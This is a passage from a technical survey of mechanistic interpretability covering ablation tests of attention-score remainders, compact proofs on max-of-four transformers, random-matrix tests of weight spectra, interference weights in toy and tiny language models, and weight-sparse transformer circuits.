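A few patterns account for most of the variation in the scores on any one passage, although the weights are spread over many directions. Lee argues that the important directions change with the text, so one cannot keep a fixed few and delete the rest. A remainder that seems to have little effect when the model processes novels may still matter for computer code.

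### Replacing the remainder

Testing whether the model depends on the remainder requires changing the remainder and measuring the effect. Let $M$ be a head's query-key matrix, $PMP$ its concept part and $N = M - PMP$ its remainder.

1. Measure the loss of the original model, and the loss with $M$ set to zero, which makes the head attend equally to all available tokens. These two values give the scale for the other results.
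2. Keep only the concept part by replacing $M$ with $PMP$.
3. Keep only the remainder by replacing $M$ with $N$.
4. Keep the concept part and replace the remainder with a random matrix that has the same singular values. To do this, draw two random rotations $S_1$ and $S_2$ that mix the leftover directions among themselves and leave the concept directions fixed. Then
$$S_1 M S_2^\top = PMP + S_1 N S_2^\top.$$
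In practice, one replaces $W_K$ with $W_K S_1^\top$ and $W_Q$ with $W_Q S_2^\top$. The head keeps its rank, and rotary embeddings work as before. Repeat this with many draws.
5. Measure every version on ordinary text and, separately, on rare inputs, such as facts that appear only a few times in the training data.

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The concept part alone matches the original on all inputs | The model does not need the remainder on these inputs |
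| It matches on ordinary inputs but not on rare ones | The remainder matters in unusual cases |
| It does worse, and a random remainder restores the loss | The size of the remainder matters, but not its particular directions |
| It does worse, and a random remainder does not help | The remainder has learned structure that the chosen concepts leave out |
| It matches, but adding a random remainder does damage | The trained remainder is harmless because of how its directions are arranged |
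| The remainder alone does better than equal attention | The remainder does useful work without the concept part |
| The concept part alone does better than the original | The remainder interferes with this task |

Randomly rotating the remainder can change how strongly it affects the scores, because activations vary more along some leftover directions than others. Comparing the standard deviation of its contribution before and after the rotation measures this change, and rescaling the random version corrects for a large difference. Other heads may also compensate for a missing remainder, so repeating the test on several heads at once helps.

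The effect on rare inputs needs to be measured separately. *The Truth is in There* (2023) describes an experiment on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, that kept only the largest singular components of one matrix. With the best choice of matrix, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3 to 24.1 percent, and the gains were largest on facts that are rare in the training data. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly on the training data, from 4.8 to 5.0 for feed-forward input matrices. A researcher who measured only average loss would have concluded that the small components were mildly useful and missed the harm they did to rare facts.

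When the matrix kept only its small components, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type, or a common word such as "the". The paper's hypothesis is that the small components store competing answers. But the rest of the model was intact and may have supplied the right type by itself. Replacing the small components with a random matrix, as in step 4, would help separate these explanations.

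### Picking the largest of four numbers

The most thorough study of a remainder uses very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. Their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can check them all.

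Gross and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings into the query-key matrix, which gives a 64-by-64 table of scores with one row for each query number and one column for each key number. The table's largest singular value is near 7,800, and the next is near 13. The query side of the leading component is almost constant, so the number in the query position hardly affects where the head attends. The key side, which they call the size direction, rises steadily with the key number. Each increase of one in the key number raises the scaled score by about 1.24, which gives the token about 3.4 times as much attention. The value-output matrix copies whatever number the head attends to, so the model outputs the largest number.

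The scores also have a part that depends on the positions of the numbers. Its entries average only 0.31 after scaling. When Gross and colleagues set this part to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the models do not need it.

The rest of the 64-by-64 table has at most 31 further singular values, none above about 13, so together they account for less than 0.01 percent of the squared norm. They still make it much harder to prove that the model is accurate.

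### Proof as worst-case ablation

An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained part of a model to zero, to its average or to random values. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because the proof has to hold even if the unexplained part takes the values that would hurt the model's performance most. If the model's answer is still correct with those values, it is also correct with the real ones.

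The proofs differ in how much computation they use. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The cubic proof splits the model into its attention scores, its copying step and the direct path around the head. It then checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the query position and one other. This is enough because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right when the remaining positions all hold the same number, whichever number from a given set that is, it is also right when they hold a mixture of numbers from that set.

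| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Faster, with the full query-key table | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Faster, with a low-rank query-key table | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| The same, bounding the remainder by singular values only | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ |

The models are the same in every row, and only the guarantee changes. Most of the drop from 0.953 to 0.675 comes from assuming the worst case for several parts of the model separately, although those worst cases may never occur together. The query-key remainder is not the main cause, since the faster proof reaches only 0.702 even with the full table. The remainder lowers the guarantee only slightly if the proof bounds it carefully, but a great deal if the proof uses only its largest singular value.

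The reported averages allow a rough calculation, which Gross and colleagues do not give in this form, of how much a remainder this small could do. Attention depends on differences between scores in the same row. To get the difference between columns $i$ and $j$, one multiplies the table by a vector with 1 in place $i$, −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, and a matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value. The largest possible shift after scaling is therefore

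$$\frac{13 \times \sqrt2}{\sqrt{32}} \approx \frac{13 \times 1.414}{5.66} \approx 3.2.$$

The leading component has a huge singular value, but it has to cover all 64 numbers, so the attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only about 1.2. In the worst case, the remainder could make the head attend more to a number than to one that is two larger. If the head could attend only to a number and its successor, the successor's share of attention could fall from 77 to about 12 percent.

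### How small errors compound

The actual errors are much smaller than this bound. Gross and colleagues also studied a slightly smaller remainder, made by removing the leading components from each of the four matrices that produce the table: both sets of embeddings, $W_Q$, and $W_K$. They computed the largest score difference in any row exactly and compared it with several bounds. The last two columns of the table below show Gross and colleagues' averages divided by $\sqrt{32}$ and then by 1.24, the step between neighbouring numbers.

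| Method | Unscaled | Scaled | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.99 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 11.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 46.8 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,670 | 472 | 382 |

The bounds get looser when they use less information about how the matrices fit together. Multiplying the largest singular values assumes that each matrix maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. The four matrices have largest singular values of about 3.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.8. These multiply to 33, but the largest singular value of the matrices' product is 8.4. The bound is too high by a factor of about 4 after three multiplications, or 1.6 for each. At that rate, it would be too high by a factor of nearly 100 after ten multiplications.

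Some knowledge of the matrices makes the bound tighter. For a product $AB$, the difference between two entries in row $r$ satisfies

$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} \le \sum_k |A_{rk}| \max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki} - B_{kj}).$$

In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this inequality lowered the bound from 10.7 to 7.94, against an exact value of 1.85. Removing the first two singular components from all four matrices before multiplying them lowered the bound further, to 5.67. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. In that case, an analyst could observe that the errors stay small but could not prove it without redoing most of the computation.

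Errors also add up across layers. If 20 layers each contribute an error of the same size, the total is at most 20 times one error, but only about 4.5 times if the errors are independent. Lee leaves open whether errors in attention cancel or amplify across a language model. Within single heads, keeping the top 20 components of the scores preserves at least 96 percent of their squared norm, yet it moves 9 to 15 percent of the attention for an average query, depending on the model, and 26 to 42 percent for the worst query in the passage.

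Gross and colleagues also tested whether their small remainder is random. The entries of the four leftover matrices follow nearly normal distributions, as noise would. But when they replaced the entries with random draws from the same distributions, the largest score difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real model's value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainder has some structure. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because a large maximum usually exceeds the second-largest number by more, so errors there do less harm during training. If so, the structure need not have a function.

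### Comparing singular values with those of random matrices

Random matrix theory provides a test that needs only the weights. Take a large matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m \le n$, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, nearly all its singular values lie between

$$\sigma\sqrt n\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt n\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

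For a 1,000-by-4,000 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$, the singular values lie between about 0.63 and 1.90. Networks usually start training from random matrices, so singular values outside this range suggest that training has changed the matrix in those directions. The values inside the range are called the bulk.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied the test to Pythia, Llama 3.1-8B and the older language model BERT. In the blocks they examined, query, key and value matrices had singular values above the law's upper edge, while attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the law. They then compared each matrix's input-side singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering it. Vectors with singular values outside the law's range overlapped strongly with the principal components,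 and those inside it overlapped much less, so the outliers are connected to the data that the model processes.

A bulk that fits the law can still contain information. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports that GPT-2's token embeddings have about 10 to 30 outliers and a bulk that follows the random prediction closely. If a designer gave every token its own random vector, the whole matrix would fit the law perfectly, but each row would still identify its token. The test can detect patterns that many tokens share, but not whether the differences between individual tokens matter.

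The test also depends heavily on the estimate of $\sigma$. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, examined 11 models and estimated the noise variance from the median squared singular value, divided by $1 + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix of pure noise, this formula gives only about a third of the true variance, a much larger error than the slight inexactness they describe. With the standard formula for the upper edge, about 31 percent of that matrix's singular values then count as outliers, and these account for about 72 percent of its squared norm.

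The reported counts are not far above these levels. In LLaMA-2-7B, 37 percent of the singular values in the query matrices and 34 percent in the output matrices count as outliers. The value matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B are far from square, and pure noise of that shape would give about 10 percent outliers, almost exactly the observed share. Dewage and colleagues found far fewer outliers in the value matrices of models whose heads share keys and values, and interpreted this as a different way of storing information, but much of the difference could come from the shape of the matrices.

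The ablations are informative even if the threshold is wrong. Removing all the supposed outliers from Mistral-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 0.627 to 0.269, where guessing gives 0.25. But this ablation removed between 44 and 88 percent of the squared norm, depending on the type of matrix, so a collapse was likely whatever the components represented.

Removing parts of the bulk also hurt performance. In LLaMA-1-7B, removing 139,423 randomly chosen bulk singular values lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, by only 0.7 points, but the MMLU score fell from 0.352 to 0.292, a loss of more than half the model's margin over guessing. In LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues removed 7,013 bulk singular values from the value matrices, about a fifth of those matrices' total, and the MMLU score fell from 0.660 to 0.254. They conclude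 that the bulk is "not purely random noise". Each result comes from a single random selection, so the exact figures could change with another draw.

Products of weight matrices need a different baseline because their entries are not independent, even if both factors are random. For a large square matrix of pure noise, the largest singular value is 2 times the root mean square of all the singular values, but for a product of two such matrices it is about 2.6 times. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics* (2025) nevertheless applies Marchenko–Pastur measures to the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ during training. An analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying many pairs of random matrices with the same shapes as $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and comparing the real product with the results.

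### Small and random-looking components that models need

Looking only for unusually large singular values misses part of what a model learns. Staats and colleagues removed the singular values of all matrices of one type in Pythia, a tenth at a time. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. These matrices are not square, so all their singular values start well above zero. A value below the lower edge suggests that training has weakened the matrix's response to one direction relative to others. In one block of Pythia, the directions with the smallest values came to match the activations only late in training.

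Small singular values can also become important during fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between five runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They suggest this is why *The Truth is in There*, which did not fine-tune its models first, found gains from removing small components. A remainder that can be removed from a base model without harm therefore needs to be tested again after fine-tuning.

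Even random weights can be essential to a network. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46 percent accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5 percent. They then removed singular values that made up 80 percent of the total in the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50 percent, but the frozen one fell to chance. Its frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had adapted to their particular random values. Comparison with random matrices would therefore classify the frozen layers as noise, even though the removal test shows that the network depends on them.

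Learned structure can also be present without any outlier. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, derive the full distribution of singular values for a simple trained attention layer, and in their theory training changes the bulk as well as producing outliers. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, study matrices in which no singular value is large compared with the whole. They assume normally distributed inputs and let the dimension $d$ grow without limit. The average loss then depends on only a few summary numbers. When the data come from a model with a known attention matrix $M^*$, one of these is the overlap

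$$\frac1d \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(M M^{*\top}\right),$$

which measures how closely the learned matrix $M$ matches $M^*$. Many singular components contribute to this overlap, each by a small amount. Rotating $M$ at random would leave all its singular values unchanged but reduce the overlap almost to zero. A comparison of singular values could not detect that change, but the random replacement in step 4 could, because the loss would rise.

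## Large weights between concepts that do no work

A weight matrix can connect two concepts strongly even though the connection does nothing useful. This can happen even if the analyst has correctly found both concept directions and computed the coefficient. In a model with superposition, concept directions overlap, so a matrix that connects some concepts also connects others.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

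Suppose a network receives three numbers, one for each concept, and has to output them unchanged after passing them through a two-dimensional space. One solution places the three concept directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network multiplies its input by $W$ to enter the small space and by $W^\top$ to leave it. The virtual weights from input concepts to output concepts are therefore the entries of $W^\top W$:

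$$\text{intended: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{observed: } W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unintended connection is half as large as the intended ones. No $W$ could produce the identity matrix, which has rank 3, because any map that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

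The effect of the −0.5 entries depends on the data. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, the last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the bias, the results are as follows.

| Active concepts | Intended output | Before the ReLU | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
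| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The unintended connections have no effect if the concepts never occur together, but they make the output worse if the concepts do. The network has not learned to treat the second concept as evidence against the first, though someone reading the matrix might conclude that it has.

The problem grows with the number of concepts. If $n$ concept directions of length one share $d$ dimensions, the squared entries of $W^\top W$ add up to at least $n^2/d$, and the intended connections account for $n$ of this. With three concepts in two dimensions, the minimum total is 4.5, of which 1.5 is unintended. With eight times as many concepts as dimensions, the unintended connections contribute at least seven times as much to the sum as the intended ones. A large share of the squared norm in the concept-to-concept block is therefore weak evidence that the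 model uses those connections.

### Distance from an ideal weight, or effect on the loss

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give two definitions of interference. One compares each observed virtual weight $U_{ij}$ with an ideal weight $U^*_{ij}$, the value it would have if the model did not need to compress its concepts:

$$U_{ij} = U^*_{ij} + I_{ij}.$$

The interference $I_{ij}$ is the actual weight minus its ideal value, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. If the ideal value is 1 and compression has shrunk the weight to 0.7, the interference is −0.3.

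The other definition uses $\Delta L(U_{ij})$, the rise in loss from removing the weight $U_{ij}$ and changing nothing else. A weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The shrunken weight of 0.7 would normally count as entirely real, because the network does worse without it.

In the 120-degree example both definitions classify the weights the same way, but they can disagree when concepts occur together. Suppose two words appear either together or not at all, and the network stores both in the same direction, each with length $1/\sqrt2$. Then all four entries of $W^\top W$ are 0.5. When both words are present, each output is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, which is correct. If the ideal is the identity matrix, the connections between the two words are interference, but removing them would halve the outputs.

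In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle, as those for the days of the week do in language models. Words with related meanings clustered most clearly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

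The penalty has this effect because sharing directions takes smaller weights. Giving each of $n$ concepts a direction of length one requires a squared norm of about $n$, whereas projecting the data onto its $m$ most important directions requires only $m$. The overlap between two directions therefore does not determine whether their interference is harmful. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that combines overlap with the concepts' activity in the data. It separates helpful from harmful interference, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

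The loss-based definition is well suited to finding which connections in a finished model are useful, because it does not require an ideal weight that nobody can observe. But the results apply only to the data used to measure the loss.

### What two training runs agree on

Olah and colleagues trained a network to reproduce 100 concepts through 20 dimensions, with each concept active 2 percent of the time. They trained it twice with different random seeds and compared each virtual weight in one run with the same weight in the other. The weights that lowered the loss were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. With longer training, the weights that lowered the loss matched perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still did not match.

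Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a connection is real. Olah and colleagues found that some toy networks settle on the same arrangement of directions in every run, so their interference would also match between runs. The comparison also requires the same concepts in both runs. This is easy for input and output tokens, but features from two separately trained dictionaries would first need to be matched.

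In that network, a size threshold would remove much of the interference. In language models it often would not, because useful and useless weights overlap in size. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had found such an overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text. To reproduce it, Olah and colleagues trained a network on a less uniform task:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

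where $A$ connects 128 input concepts to 128 outputs in eight separate groups, with only a tenth of the possible connections within each group, and $v$ is −0.1 everywhere. The network had to pass all this through 16 dimensions, and its useful and useless weights overlapped strongly in size.

They also tried a toy network with two sets of 100 concepts, where concepts from different sets never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This fits the 120-degree example, in which an unintended connection does no harm if its two concepts never occur together. Large virtual weights can therefore be common between such concepts, where they are never used.

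Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main patterns of the 128-concept network, although they had to freeze its first matrix at random values to do so reliably.

### A language model expanded into 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and about 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has no normalization layers, so the path between any two units is a fixed product of matrices.

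The concepts at the two ends of the model are easy to identify because they are the input tokens and the possible next tokens. For the feed-forward layer, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. They then multiplied the matrices between every pair of units.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token score | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
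| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 |
| Query token or position to key token or position, four heads | 104.9 |
| Attended token or position to next-token score, four heads | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position to feature, four heads | 83.9 |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's outputs exactly. They cannot all vary freely, because every connection passes through the same 256 dimensions. Removing one virtual weight therefore changes the expanded model in a way that no edit to the original parameters could reproduce.

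### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens, and let $a$ list what the weight adds to each token's score. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

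$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The quantity $a^\top F a$ is the variance of the entries of $a$ under the token probabilities $p$. It is zero if the weight raises every score equally, since this leaves the softmax output unchanged.

If the weight affects the score of only one token $j$, the formula becomes

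$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source. Consider two weights from the same input token. One has size 2 and points to a token with probability 0.0001, and the other has size 0.5 and points to a token with probability 0.3. Whenever the input token occurs, they contribute about 0.0002 and 0.026, so the smaller weight is about 130 times as effective. A large weight has little effect if the other paths through the model have already made its target very unlikely.

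Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, which is Olah and colleagues' loss-based measure. For a weight that affects only token $j$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise. The logarithm is negative for a positive weight, because raising the score of $j$ takes probability away from all other tokens. The second term is the benefit when $j$ turns out to be correct.

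Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness of every virtual weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is harder to measure because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The average may be close to zero, so they measured it only for selected weights and for random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

### When large weights mislead and when they do not

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the feed-forward path ranks "ATION" first. "E" ranks first overall because it scores fairly high on all three.

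The largest weight from "IN" to a next-token score is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero and the logarithm is negative, so the weight can only raise the loss. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, the top of the list consisted of upper-case endings that plausibly follow "IN", with "T" first and "E" second. Both ends of the "utions" connection are single tokens, so an error in finding the concepts cannot explain the large weight.

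Size also poorly distinguishes effective weights from ineffective ones. Among the weights from "IN" to next-token scores, the median is about a third as large as the largest but about 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

Large weights are sometimes informative, however. In one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. The most negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

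Other features fall between these cases. One responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights point to Arabic characters. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but some of the most harmful weights remain near the top, mixed with helpful ones.

Position in the text has little effect on one feature that activates on line breaks in code, even though the feature's largest positive weights from the input come from positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average. Their sum is nearly constant, and even its largest value is only about 30 percent of what the feature needs to become active.

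The line-break token's own weight is weakly positive, so it is hard to find by size, while some other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights. Effectiveness and helpfulness both pick out these token weights, which help explain when the feature is active. Attention provides the signal that the text is code at both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive on the other whitespace.

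The measures do not solve the problem of cancellation in general, because they apply to one weight at a time. The position weights may rank low partly because each position occurs only once in 1,024 tokens, so any one position weight has a small average effect.

### How many connections remain

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order from least to most effective. They measured the loss in nats, units based on natural logarithms. The original model has a loss of 3.38 on new text, and uniform guessing would give 8.32.

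| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 |

At every level of removal, removing weights by size did far more damage than removing them by effectiveness. But even after removing 85 percent by effectiveness, 50 million weights remained, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1 percent remained, about as many as the original parameters, the model performed much worse.

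In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7 percent had no effect. The 47.6 percent figure overstates how many weights are known to help, because a weight with no real benefit has about an even chance of a positive estimate. Even so, tens of percent of the weights have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

The harmful weights are numerous, but their effects are small. In the sample, the positive values add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights gives a total benefit of about 6.1 nats and a total harm of about 0.5. The difference of 5.6 is plausible because it is close to the 4.9 nats by which the model beats uniform guessing. However, the effects of individual weights are not additive, and a few large values dominate both totals.

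Because of these results, Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the choice of units, not the filter. Helpfulness measures how useful a weight is more directly than any score that takes less compute. If tens of percent of the weights help, and filtering by effectiveness already reaches a similar density, a better score cannot remove many more weights without losing useful ones.

The same model could be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that begin one. Linking the tokens individually takes 10,000 connections. Using the concepts "ends a word" and "begins a word" takes 201, one between the concepts and 200 to record which tokens belong to them. Turner and colleagues suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech for this reason. They also note that several of their transcoder features,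 and probably the attention heads, mix unrelated functions.

A better filter may still be possible, because many of the helpful weights contribute almost nothing. In the sample, 2.4 percent of all weights account for 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. Someone willing to lose a little accuracy might therefore keep far fewer weights, if the single-weight measurements still hold when many weights are removed at once.

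Arora and colleagues tested this in the 128-concept toy network by choosing weights jointly. Their method gives every virtual weight a score. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Ranking weights by these scores separated useful from useless weights much better than ranking them by size or by the measures that need less computation. The network had a lower loss with the best subset of weights than with all of them. Because the network learned a task with few true connections, the result shows what joint selection can do when a sparse answer exists, but not that one exists for a language model in terms of its tokens and features.

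### Training models with few nonzero weights

Another way to get a sparse description is to train the model so that most of its weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

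Researchers found the part of a model that performs a given task by learning which units they could freeze, each at its average activation, while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The remaining units form a circuit. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in three steps.

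1. The first feed-forward layer has one neuron that activates on any opening quotation mark, and another whose sign depends on whether the mark is single or double.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's output in its keys, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could realistically check them all.

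Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to count how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and it did in both the complete sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction on new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a readable diagram. This circuit is also harder to trace, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

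Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the leading models. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the activations of the two. In early tests, they changed a concept in the sparse model, used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, and saw the expected effect on its output.

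Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the cost by starting from an existing model. They approximate each matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices with few nonzero entries. By default, they minimise the error on the model's actual activations $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2,$$

so that they do not spend connections on directions the model rarely uses. The method needed less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders and other trained replacements needed for the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues applied it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

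### Testing single weights in sparse models

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the weight may have other functions elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short description can predict when a weight matters across all of a model's text.

1. Remove one nonzero weight from a feed-forward layer and find the tokens where the predictions change most.
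2. Show these to a language model and have it write 100 short Python functions, each of which is a guess at what the places have in common.
3. For each function, restore the weight only where the function returns "true", and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back. This is the recovery.
4. Restore the weight only where the function returns "false". This gives the inverse, which should be small.
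5. Take the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse as the score, reject functions that return "true" at more than half of all tokens, and keep the best of the rest.
6. Repeat the measurement on ten other pieces of text.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only at digits brings the loss back to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere except at digits gives a loss of 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, so "matters at digits" passes the threshold of 0.75.

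| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Without the check on new text, nearly one in eight weights in Pythia would have seemed interpretable, so most of those descriptions fitted only the passages that had produced them.

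Part of the gap between sparse and ordinary models may come from the measurement, because single weights in an ordinary model have smaller effects, and small effects give noisy scores. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still do better on weights with effects of similar size, but their sample from Pythia contained no weights with large effects. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the better sparse model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no description that passes reliably, although functions that can check more than a few neighbouring tokens might lower that share.

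### Small circuits that differ from the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeats the main experiment of Gao and colleagues with two-layer models trained on simple stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look readable. But it also reports four signs that what a circuit does can differ from what the full model does.

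- The search for a circuit succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the model had to say "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.
- In the full model, one attention head focuses on the name in the sentence. In the circuit for pronouns, the same head attends equally to all tokens and gets the right answer in another way.
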